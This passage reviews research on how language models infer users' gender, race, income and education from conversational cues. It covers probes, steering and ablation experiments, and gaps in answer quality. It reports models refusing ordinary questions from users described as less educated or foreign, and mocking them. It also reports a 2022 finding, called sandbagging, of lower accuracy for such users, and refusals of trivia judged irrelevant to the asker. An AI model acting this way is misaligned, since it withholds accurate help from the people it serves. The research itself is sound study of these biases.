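### When topics override an introduction

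Guessing a user's demographics from a mention of miso soup may be reasonable if the model has no other evidence. But after a user has written "I'm a woman", mentioning beer, however often, should not change the model's inference about her gender. When users discussed neutral topics, Llama's probes still identified the stated attribute more than 90% of the time after six rounds. But when women discussed male-stereotyped topics, the gender probe classified them as men 38.6% of the time, up from 0.4% with neutral topics. It classified men as women 28.6% of the time after female-stereotyped topics, up from 1.4%.

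Llama mostly kept the race a user had stated. The exception was that its probe classified users who had called themselves White as Asian 54.2% of the time after Asian-stereotyped topics, and 25.2% of the time even after neutral topics.

Stereotyped topics overrode users' stated identities more often in Gemma. When users introduced themselves as Black and then discussed Hispanic-stereotyped topics, the probe predicted Hispanic 74.2% of the time and Black 23.9%, though it had to choose one and some people are both. It correctly classified 84.6% of non-binary users after neutral topics, but classified 59.8% of them as women after female-stereotyped topics and 56.4% as men after male-stereotyped ones. White-stereotyped topics rarely led the probe to predict White for users who had stated another race.

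In OLMo, when users who had said they were men discussed female-stereotyped topics, the share that the probe classified as male fell from 81.2% to 42.2%, but the probe never classified them as female.

A model can still use what the user wrote after the reading changes. When the researchers asked Llama "What is my gender?" at the end of the conversations in which women had discussed male-stereotyped topics, it answered correctly 97.6% of the time. Llama could look up the answer in the introduction, which was still in the conversation. The stereotyped topics had changed the activations at the end of the inserted sentence, and these may or may not be the activations that shape an ordinary answer.

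### Which small cues move the reading

Six stereotyped topics in a row are an unusually strong cue. In August 2026, one researcher measured the effect of weaker cues by editing 48 neutral messages to Llama-3.2-3B, on subjects such as travel, cooking and money. The edits produced 520 pairs of messages, with a single difference within each pair. The researcher then used probes to read the model's inferences about the user's attributes before and after each edit.

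| Edit | Change in the probes' predictions |
|---|---|
| One emoji | Gender changed in 15% of messages, always from male to female; SES changed in 25% |
| A luxury word, such as "five-star" | SES changed in 6 of 10 messages |
| A budget word, such as "cheapest" | SES changed in 1 of 16 messages |
| More complex grammar | Education rose in about 17% of messages |
| Typos | Education changed in 8% of messages, almost always downwards |
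| All lowercase, or no punctuation | Education fell in 7% of messages |
| British spelling, or "I am" for "I'm" | Almost none |

The emoji had a larger average effect on inferred gender than an explicit disclosure did. The gender probe also had a strong male default, assigning "male" a probability of 0.94 on a neutral question. "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, while "As a mum of three" lowered it only to about 0.5. The two phrases nevertheless had equally strong effects on the weighted sum that the probe converts into a probability. The sum was about 2.75 for the neutral question, 5.5 for the father and 0 for the mother, so each phrase moved it by about 2.75, which in the mother's case was just enough to cancel the default. If the probe had started at 0.5, the same shift would have given "female" a probability of 0.94.

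The probe scored "My husband and I" at 0.97 for male, slightly higher than the neutral question. One phrase is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a probe that responds to the word "husband" rather than to the speaker's gender.

The probes replicated those of Chen and colleagues, so Garg's objection to the role-played conversations may apply here too. If GPT-3.5 gave its female characters more emojis, a probe could have learned the association from those conversations. Probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed a similar pattern, with rank correlations of about 0.9. But if all the probes learned from the same role-plays, they would tend to agree however similar or different the models were.

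### Guesses from neutral questions

A default matters most when a message contains few cues. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with 212 questions on subjects such as finance, healthcare and hospitality, excluding any with names, pronouns or culturally specific references. They asked 18 models to infer the gender, race, socioeconomic status, education and location of each question's writer, and counted any answer other than "unknown" or an equivalent as an unwarranted inference.

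OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and xAI's Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Larger models did not consistently guess more or less often than smaller ones. Some models guessed some attributes much more often than others. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, inferred education for more than 95% of the questions but seldom inferred gender or race. When they guessed, most models guessed that the user was male, White, urban, highly educated and of high socioeconomic status.

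One question was "What should I know before going on a cruise?" A model answered that the person asking was probably a woman, because women plan their leisure travel ahead, and White, because White people take more cruises. It also inferred that the person had high socioeconomic status because cruises are expensive, lived in a city because cruise terminals are nearby, and was well educated because they were looking for information.

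The researchers had told the models to infer something, so a high rate of guessing partly measures how readily a model follows instructions. When Panda and colleagues added instructions that favoured abstaining, the models guessed substantially less, without any retraining. The experiment doesn't show that the same models guess when a user simply asks about cruises.

The questions also contain cues, if a cue is anything that correlates with an attribute. Cruises cost money, so "above-average income" might be right more often than not. Panda and colleagues treat abstention as correct because the question doesn't establish its author's income, a stricter standard than being right on average. The defaults for gender and race are harder to defend. A model that answers "male" without any cue is wrong about every woman, and the only races offered as answers were Black and White.

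Whether a model assumes by default that a user is male or female can depend on how researchers ask, so a male default in one test may not hold in others. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, found that Llama 3.1 models almost always made the main character female when asked to write a story about the user.

### How often the guesses are right about real people

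Chen and colleagues' dashboard was right 78% of the time after six turns, but it was more accurate for men than for women. Over all turns, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. If the three attributes counted equally and the whole gap came from the gender guesses, those guesses were about 35 percentage points more accurate for men. Guessing "male" by default would produce a gap like that, but with only 19 participants, the difference could be chance.

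Choi and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, tested inferences about gender on a larger scale. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chat models and people from many countries who also filled in a survey about themselves. They trained a decoder rather than a linear probe. The decoder is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It learned from synthetic examples covering 74 attributes, such as how often a user exercises, but not gender.

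On PRISM, the decoder's answers about gender matched the survey 61% of the time. When asked directly to guess, the model matched it 56% of the time. Both are far below the 0.94 that Chen and colleagues' probe reached on role-plays, and not far above the 50% that random guessing between two equally likely answers would give.

Choi and colleagues were more interested in whether the decoder could predict the model's own inference, right or wrong. To find out what Llama 3.1 8B had inferred, they added a request to the end of each conversation, such as "Write a hypothetical but realistic Wikipedia biography infobox for me." They generated ten answers to each request and had GPT-4.1-mini judge which gender the answers implied. They call the result the model's revealed belief. The decoder's predictions matched this revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than they matched the survey.

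If both percentages cover the same conversations, the decoder and the revealed belief gave the same wrong gender in at least 12% of them, because they agreed in 73% and the decoder was right in at most 61%. We would expect this if the decoder was reading the model's inference and that inference was often wrong. Scoring the decoder against the survey would have counted those cases as decoder failures.

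Writers reveal more about themselves in some kinds of text than in others. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer essay writers' demographics from the text alone, while *Topics as Proxies* found that models infer poorly from real chat conversations. Essays are often long and about the writer's own views or life, unlike a request for a recipe. The chat result is probably the better guide to ordinary use, at least for a single conversation. Stored memory could change this by combining cues from hundreds of chats, but none of these studies measured accuracy over months of use.

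### What a model encodes and what it answers

Asking a model about a user's demographics may not reveal what it has inferred. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked questions such as "What is my race?" after conversations in which users had said nothing about themselves. The three models named the stereotyped group in at most 2.4% of their answers, whatever the topic. After conversations on Asian-stereotyped topics, Gemma never answered "Asian", although the probe predicted it 98.8% of the time.

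Answers sometimes revealed an inference about the user's race or gender even when the request hadn't asked for it. After a conversation on Asian-stereotyped topics, the researchers told Llama, "Write a story about me attending a cultural festival from my culture." The story included Korean street food and K-pop. Across five such questions about race, the share of Llama's answers that named Hispanic people, and no other group, rose from zero to 34.3% after Hispanic-stereotyped topics. This count relies on explicit group names, so it can miss inferences, such as one in a story about the Lunar New Year that never uses the word "Asian".

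A model can encode a user's attribute and still fail to name it when asked, even if the user has stated it. When users gave their SES in the introduction and then discussed neutral topics, Gemma's probe still identified it 99.8% of the time after six rounds. When asked directly, Gemma named the user's SES in 61% of conversations just after the introduction and in none after six rounds. Llama, given the same conversations, still named it 97.4% of the time after six rounds. The models may differ because their developers trained them to handle personal questions differently. When the researchers checked answers manually, those that named no group usually resembled a standard disclaimer about having no access to personal data.

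A model may also encode an attribute in a form it cannot easily use to answer a question. In a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a researcher tried to distinguish this from reluctance to answer. Probes could identify the age group of Chen and colleagues' role-played users with high accuracy, but when the researcher asked the model for the age group, it mostly answered "child", whoever the user was. The researcher then assigned each age group a random six-character code and asked for the code instead, so that the model didn't have to state an age. It still did badly, and again did best on children. Adding the direction for the correct age to the activations improved both kinds of answer. However, matching a user to a random code is hard for a model of this size, so the failure may not reveal much about larger models.

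Methods that read a model's activations don't rely on its self-reports. On PRISM, Choi and colleagues' decoder outperformed direct questioning by five percentage points. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) go further by training such a decoder to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Outsiders can't use either method on a commercial model whose activations are private, so they can only compare its answers. GPT-5, for example, almost always abstained in Panda and colleagues' test, yet its career recommendations still changed with the user's sport.

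## Whether the encoded attribute changes the answer

GPT-5's shifting recommendations show that a cue can affect an answer, but not how. The sport may have changed the model's estimate of the user's gender, or it may have influenced the choice of occupation without the model estimating gender at all. Researchers have to intervene on the model's activations to distinguish these explanations.

Suppose a model includes nursing in 10% of the career lists it writes for the wrestler and 30% of those it writes for the dancer. A researcher who has found a gender direction in the model's activations might raise the wrestler's figure to 60% by steering towards "woman", but a mention of dance class may move the activations much less than the steering did.

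Ablation can show that ordinary answers depend on the direction. If nursing appears in 25% of the dancer's lists instead of 30% after the researcher removes the direction, the model was using it. But if nursing also falls from 10% to 5% of the wrestler's lists, the gap between the two writers is still 20 points, so the direction doesn't explain why nursing appears more often in the dancer's lists.

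That explanation requires mediation, meaning that the cue changes the activations along the direction, and this change then alters the answer. To test it, the researcher can keep the wrestling message but give the activations the value along the gender direction that they have after the dance message. Researchers call this activation patching. If nursing rises from 10% to 15%, then

effect through the direction = 15 − 10 = 5 points

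total effect of the cue = 30 − 10 = 20 points

and most of the cue's effect takes some other route. The model might associate dance with fitness and fitness with health care, whoever is writing.

### What steering can do

In their dashboard study, Chen and colleagues steered LLaMa2Chat-13B using directions from their control probes. They added 8 times the relevant direction to the model's activations in layers 20 to 29 and had the model answer 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 then judged whether the answers suited the kind of user the researchers had set. The success rate ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, depending on the attribute.

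In one case, with socioeconomic status set to low, the model told a user who wanted to travel to Hawaii that no direct flights existed. The setting changed a statement of fact, rather than a recommendation such as a cheaper route, even though a passenger's income doesn't affect where airlines fly.

The model may still have had the right information. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered factual questions from users with identities such as "teenager" or "senior citizen". The researchers trained a probe to tell from the activations whether an answer was true. They found that the identities changed which answers the model gave but left this internal information largely intact. If the Hawaii case worked the same way, steering made the model less likely to mention the flights without erasing its information about them.

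Steering can also have very large effects. An August 2026 experiment, by the researcher who tested emojis and typos in *What gives you away*, steered Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B while they gave salary advice. Steering towards higher SES raised the recommended salary by 141%, enough to turn $50,000 into about $120,000.

The researcher then tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, using only cues. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini advised the first user to ask for about $147,500 and the second to ask for about $145,000, though it later estimated their incomes at $800,000 to $1 million and about $85,000, respectively. Claude showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income, though it pointed to Aspen and boarding school as clues.

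The researcher asked for the income estimates only after the salary advice, so Gemini may not have estimated income until then. Cues had more effect on the answers to other requests. A cheerful request for a book, with an emoji, more often got romances, while a blunt one got science fiction and thrillers. The researcher guesses that later training has left the stereotypes in place but limited where models act on them. The small models' 141% doesn't show that they would have failed the same test, because they were responding to a deliberate push rather than a mention of Aspen.

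A direction may also represent something other than its label. *It's How You Ask* built one from the difference between wording more common among women and wording more common among men. Moderate steering towards the women's side made the model's answers more hesitant, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Hedging was part of the wording used to define the direction, so the model may have been copying a style. The strongest steering made the text incoherent.

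Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction that could change a model's decisions when used for steering, even though the model didn't normally rely on it. To find the direction, they took the average activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Three models then decided whether to hire each of 111 candidates for an IT job. Steering against this expertise direction cut the share that Llama-3-8B would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. Without steering, only the two Gemma models' decisions were sensitive to the direction, while Llama relied on other attributes of the candidates.

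### Following a cue through to the answer

Chen and colleagues looked for mediation in *What Kind of User Are You?*, which they presented at a workshop in 2025. They split the path from cue to answer into two steps:

1. They used probes to measure how a user's attributes in the input affect the model's activations. They also deleted individual words from the user's messages and recorded how much each deletion changed the probe's prediction.
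2. They steered the activations and measured how the answers to 120 requests changed.

Steering had the same effects as giving the model the user's attributes in the prompt. As Chen and colleagues gradually increased the socioeconomic status setting, the prices of the items the model suggested changed gradually too. They write on the poster that the user model is causal in every model they tested, but in the abstract they write only that the analysis "suggests" a causal role.

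The caution is justified because showing each step separately does not show that a cue changes the answer through the encoded attribute. The cue has to move the activations along the direction that the researchers steered, and far enough to affect the answer. Steering imitates the effect of stating an attribute in the prompt, but the model may encode an inferred attribute much more weakly. The study's probes also agreed with Reddit users' self-reported gender 89.5% of the time. This supports the first step, from cue to encoded attribute, for text by real people, but the check did not include any answers to them.

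Fuentes and Mueller's other experiment shows that both steps can hold without producing the expected effect. They added statements such as "I'm a woman" to 2,000 work-related questions and measured how far the activations extended along the expertise direction. They report that gender, race and income all affected this score. Steering along the direction changed the complexity of the answers, which they measured by sentence length, syllables per word and the share of unfamiliar words. But complexity barely varied with the user's stated gender or race, though it did vary with income.

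The statements may have moved the activations too little to matter, or other parts of the model may have cancelled the effect. Fuentes and Mueller call such internal differences latent biases and warn that tests of the output alone would miss them. However, their measure of output was narrow, because two answers with the same reading level can recommend different things.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found little connection between how well a model encoded people's attributes and how much it used them. The prompts described Americans by attributes such as age and party, and the model, Mistral-7B, predicted how they would answer survey questions. For some pairs of attributes, the distances between groups in the model's activations resembled the real differences in their opinions. But swapping the entire description for another group's changed the predictions by less than 2%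 of their error.

Robbani also patched activations from one description into another, layer by layer, for six pairs of attributes. The clearest causal effect came from a pair that the model encoded poorly. For the pair it encoded best, no single layer had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. How well a model encodes an attribute is therefore poor evidence that it uses the attribute. The descriptions were of people other than the model's users, so the result does not rule out that a user's encoded attributes affect answers in a chat.

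### Matched conversations and ablation

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) is the most complete attempt to connect cues, activations and answers. Yan, Wu and Le had GPT-4o write 50 sets of conversations. The conversations in a set had the same five-turn structure, but one contained cues to a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or playground games, and another had neutral content in their place. No user stated an attribute, and every conversation ended with a request for five films.

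The researchers tested cues to nine groups defined by race, gender and age on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much the recommendations changed using the difference in meaning between the films' plot summaries and the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the group, such as *Black Panther* for Black users. One of the researchers relabelled 90 items without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and matched them on 93% of items for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age.

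Cues that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was White shifted none of them. The number of groups whose cues caused a significant shift ranged from four in Qwen3-8B to seven in Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

To find the layers involved, Yan and colleagues ran the neutral conversation and replaced the activations at its last token, one layer at a time, with those from the conversation with cues. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token:

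share recovered = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If it is 0.20 between the neutral and cued conversations and 0.05 after patching, patching the layer recovers 75% of the difference. This tests whether the layer's activations mediate the difference, but it doesn't isolate an inferred attribute, because the patch carries over everything that differs between the two conversations, including the festival or the slang itself. *It's How You Ask* has the same limitation. It patched whole activations between 1,034 pairs of prompts and found the largest effects in the earliest layers, where activations still closely reflect the individual words.

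Yan and colleagues next measured how much the cues had changed the activations in the ten layers that recovered the most:

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow. Suppose a model has two numbers per token, and its activations are (1.5, 0.5) with cues, (0.9, 1.3) without them and (1.2, 1.6) for the request alone. The difference between the first two is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, and the request's activations have length 2, so s = 0.5.

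Recommendations tended to change more in conversations with a larger s. The correlation reached 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama. For Black cues, it ranged across the models from 0.49 to 0.82 when the researchers compared plot summaries, and from 0.72 to 0.85 when they counted associated films. The correlation was generally weak where the recommendations hardly changed. Some correlation is expected, since the model computes its answer from these activations and s measures the size of a change, whatever the change is about. The correlations help locate the effect, but removing something from the activations is a stronger test.

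For that test, the researchers used conversations that combined cues to two attributes, such as race and gender. They averaged the difference between cued and neutral activations over many conversations to get a direction v of length 1 for each attribute, after taking out the part it shared with the other attribute. They then changed the activations h during generation:

h′ = (I − αvvᵀ)h

The identity matrix I leaves h unchanged, and vvᵀh is the part of h that lies along v, so the edit multiplies that part by 1 − α. Setting α = 0 does nothing, α = 1 is exact ablation, and any higher value reverses the part's direction. At α = 5, the highest setting, it is four times as large as before and points the opposite way. For the dancer in the earlier toy model, with v along θ, this would change the inner product with θ from 2.5 to −10, well past the wrestler's −1. High settings are therefore closer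 to steering the model away from a group than to removing information about it.

The next table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, as percentage-point changes in the share of recommended films associated with any group within the attribute. The last column gives the effect of telling the model to ignore the attribute.

| Model and attribute removed | Other cues present | Exact ablation (α = 1) | Best setting of α | Instruction |
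|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, gender | Race | −0.9 | −16.9 (α = 5) | +2.2 |
| Qwen, race | Age | −5.9 | −13.0 (α = 4) | −4.9 |
| Qwen, race | Gender | −1.9 | −9.2 (α = 5) | −4.4 |
| Llama, race | Gender | −1.7 | −3.0 (α = 2) | +2.5 |
| Llama, gender | Race | +2.7 | +1.4 (α = 0.5) | −7.6 |
| Llama, age | Race | +2.6 | +1.8 (α = 0.5) | −7.3 |

A reduction of 13 percentage points is about two-thirds of a film per list of five. Most of the large reductions needed a high α. Exact ablation significantly reduced the share of associated films in only three of 18 combinations of model, attribute and accompanying cues. For plot summaries, it produced a significant shift in the predicted direction in 11 of 18.

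At α = 1, pushing by the same amount along a random direction had much less effect. On Qwen's conversations with race and age cues, the random push moved the plot measure by 0.015, compared with 0.079 for the race direction. At α = 5, random pushes also changed the plots noticeably, though they did not produce the same fall in race-associated films. For this reason, Yan and colleagues regard exact ablation as the cleaner causal test. The effects of ablation are modest, but they show that some of these models' recommendations depend on the direction.

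### The topic or the user

Showing that an answer depends on a direction computed from race cues does not show that the model inferred the user's race. Someone who has just been talking about Kwanzaa may get *Black Panther* as an answer because the two topics are related. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this kind of association from a more abstract representation of the user's demographics. They claim only a link from cue to activations to answer.

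One of the researchers' results is some evidence that topics account for much of the change. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the change in activations was roughly a weighted sum of the changes each kind caused separately. The fit averaged 0.646, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers used the separate changes from a different conversation about the same two groups, the fit fell to 0.095. If every Asian cue mainly activated the same representation, "this user is Asian", the changes from one conversation should have fit another better. Most of the change seems to have been specific to the foods, festivals and phrases in each conversation.

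The averaged directions still had an effect, so the conversations must have had something in common. A further check by Yan and colleagues makes it more plausible that what they shared was partly demographic. They computed directions from conversations in which users stated their attribute and applied them to conversations that contained only cues. A direction learned from a statement such as "I'm Black" should not contain anything specific to Kwanzaa.

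Measured by plot summaries, the race direction learned from statements had about two-thirds of the effect of the one learned from cues in all three models when the conversations also contained gender cues. When they contained age cues, it had 53% of the effect in Llama, 17% in Qwen and 14% in Mistral. These figures use the best setting of α for each direction, so they include some of the general disruption that strong pushes cause. Even without that disruption, the results would be uncertain, because the words "I'm Black" may raise Black culture as a topic as well as describe the user.

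Evidence from real conversations points more strongly to topics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to such conversations and compared the advice that different people's conversations led to. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended to two people, across all the demographic attributes.

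| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two people with the same topic and the same group differ by $1,483. A change of group adds only $4 to $25 to that difference, and a change of topic adds only $173 to $194. The $1,483 probably includes the effect of finer differences in what people talked about, because the topic categories were broad, with 22 covering most of the conversations.

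In the other collection, which had 560 opening prompts that were more specific, a statistical model using topics, wording and demographics accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones.

Models' answers can differ between demographic groups because the groups discuss different topics, even if the models infer nothing about the user. For example, younger people's greater interest in job hunting partly explains why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topics to their statistical models, the influence of the demographic variables typically fell by about 15%. The remaining differences must have other sources, which may include inferences about the user.

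Luxury travel also suggests wealth, so the model could still have inferred a high income and then recommended a high salary. Probes were only modestly accurate on the same conversations, which makes this less likely as a general explanation. A more decisive experiment would again compare the user with somebody else, for example by comparing prompts that mention the user's own Kwanzaa celebration with prompts that mention a neighbour's. If the recommendations differed, and patching the attribute direction alone reproduced the difference, the model would have to be using something about the user.

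### How well suppression works

Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct the models in the conversations about miso soup and beer. When a user had stated an identity and then discussed topics stereotyped for another group, they added the probe direction for the stated group. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was each model's most likely completion of the inserted sentence in more than 77% of cases, and in 100% for many groups. The models' answers also mentioned the stated group more often. Even stronger steering degraded the text until it contained only the group's name.

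They had much less success with users who had not stated their demographic group. For these users, they steered towards the probes' "no information" class. This made the stereotyped group a less likely completion for some attributes, but the model generally named that group more often than before when answering questions such as the one about a festival "from my culture". Steering adds a direction and does not necessarily remove existing ones. The question also requires the model to choose a culture, and the only clues in the conversation are the stereotyped foods and hobbies.

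Ablation instead removes a direction from the model's activations, and Yan and colleagues got uneven results with it. Ablation significantly reduced the films associated with the targeted attribute in seven of the 18 settings, and in three of those seven it left the films associated with the other attribute unchanged. Removing gender from Mistral's activations cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points and barely affected race-associated ones. But removing race from Qwen's activations cut race-associated films by 13.0 points and also cut age-associated ones by 10.4.

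General ability fell only slightly. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, no model lost more than 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 or 2.8 at α = 5. The researchers did not check whether a probe could still read the attribute afterwards, so the information may have remained in the models even though it no longer showed in their recommendations. Yan and colleagues also note that removing a child's age could remove age-appropriate suggestions along with stereotyped ones.

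Telling a model to ignore demographics is easier than ablation, and anyone can do it. Measured by plot summaries, ablation at its best setting did at least as well as this instruction in 16 of 18 cases, and on Qwen its effect was up to 9.2 times as large. Ablation compares less favourably when measured by associated films. On Llama, the instruction cut gender- and age-associated films by 5.4 to 7.6 points, while ablation did not reduce them. On Mistral, the instruction sometimes increased stereotyped recommendations. The instruction also raised Qwen's MMLU score by 10 points, probably because adding any system prompt changed how it formatted its answers, so the Qwen comparison is hard to judge.

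Telling a model to disregard the user may do little if its advice depends on the topic of the conversation. *Topics as Proxies* reports that instructing models not to base advice on any user characteristics worked only for political questions. A model can follow such an instruction and still recommend a lower salary after a conversation about budget travel.

Some work suggests that a model could stop using an attribute without losing the ability to recognise it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed selected features from Gemma-2-9B. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the features that contributed most to the model's answers reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still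 recognise the demographics that people associate with names. For stereotypes about education, the same method increased bias, and removing features that merely correlated with the attribute worked better. They conclude that each kind of bias needs its own intervention.

Developers can also edit the text before the model reads it. The system in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* first deletes demographic cues that are irrelevant to the question. It could drop "as a senior citizen" from a question about flight times without losing any relevant information. But if a school-leaver asks for a job that leaves time for dance class at five, the class is both a demographic cue and part of the request.

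## Differences in the quality of answers

A reply that depends on who is asking may be worse for some people, or it may be different without being worse, as when a career list has nursing where another has engineering. Quality here means what a judge can score without knowing who asked:

- accuracy, meaning whether the answer is right
- refusal, meaning whether the model declines to answer
- completeness, meaning whether the answer omits something the question called for
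- respect, meaning whether the answer mocks the user or talks down to them

If a model tells the dancer that electricians in her city need a licence but tells the wrestler that they don't, one of the answers is wrong.

A short, simple answer can be as good as a long, difficult one. "Antibiotics don't work on colds" is as accurate as a page on viruses, and more useful to some readers. A simpler answer is worse if it drops a warning, condition or step that the reader needs. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that, in both India and the United States, four models gave more complex explanations when a student's profile stated a high income than when it stated a low one. For Indian profiles, the gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper counts this as a harm to poorer students. That may be right, but the complexity of an explanation does not show whether a student could solve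 the next problem after reading it.

Scoring answers without knowing who asked can also miss harms to particular users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, and argues that evaluators need to ask whom an answer puts at risk. Accurate, respectful advice on cutting calories may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

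### Biographies in front of exam questions

The worry that models give worse answers to less educated people dates from 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They reported that models gave more wrong answers to users who seemed less educated, a pattern they called sandbagging. They used one set of questions and no publicly available models. They also did not report accuracy without a biography, so readers could not tell whether one biography lowered it or the other raised it.

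Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) made these criticisms in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* and ran a larger test on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3-8B. They asked the models 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with and without a biography before each question.

The biographies stated the attributes. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, while Alexei comes from a Russian village with "not much school there" and likes fishing and old cars. But Alexei and Anika Patel, an Indian astrophysicist, also introduce themselves in broken English, so the results for non-native speakers could come from either the stated attributes or the wording. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies may be caricatures and that people seldom introduce themselves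 this way before asking a question.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. On SciQ, Claude was less accurate for less educated users, Llama showed a weaker version of this pattern, and GPT-4's small declines were not significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

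To isolate the effect of education, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
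| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 shows no significant effect. Claude's accuracy on science questions falls by 4 points for the less educated American and by 26 points for the less educated Iranian. Llama's accuracy on science questions falls by 12 to 23 points with any of the biographies, and it does worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. For Llama, the presence of a biography seems to matter more than the education it mentions.

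Country alone had little effect when users were highly educated, except in Claude. When given user biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, Claude scored 75.8% on TruthfulQA for an Iranian man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman. It scored above 81% for both Chinese users, higher than with no biography.

The researchers calculated accuracy as a share of all questions, so a refusal lowered it as much as a wrong answer. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of those asked without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% in either case. When a less educated user asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or village life, and suggested changing the subject. It gave other users the correct answer.

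Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. In one published example, Claude gives Alexei a correct but disrespectful answer, imitating his English by telling him that "bar graph is right answer".

### Repeat attempts

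Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to repeat the 2022 finding in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* but could not. They put "very educated" and "very uneducated" user biographies before 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand, and tested six models in June 2024, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, which was not a significant change. It was slightly higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one.

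This does not refute Poole-Dayan and colleagues, because Vaugrante and colleagues did not use TruthfulQA or foreign biographies, where Claude's largest losses occurred. If models repeat popular misconceptions to less educated users, a reasoning puzzle with no popular wrong answer may not reveal it. The result suggests that a user's stated low level of education does not by itself make models worse at everything.

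Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested a broader range of stated descriptions on six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They used factual questions whose answers are the same for everyone. They argue that a model may adapt its phrasing to the user but not its facts. All the main tests included an instruction telling the model to be an objective question-answering assistant.

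Some models gave less accurate answers to users described as beginning readers. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 31.0% for beginning readers and 40.8% for advanced ones. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no gap on those questions, but on very hard science questions it scored 48.5% for beginning readers and 53.8% for advanced ones. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant differences by reading level.

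User descriptions that had nothing to do with the question could reduce accuracy more than a low reading level did. With a randomly chosen description, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. Akpinar and colleagues categorized 2,000 cases in which such a description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it lacked the relevant knowledge, often on questions it had answered correctly without the description. In 206, it refused to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. It declined to name the hovercraft's inventor for a professional swimmer, and it treated a safecracker's question about the Greek parliament as a request for help with a crime.

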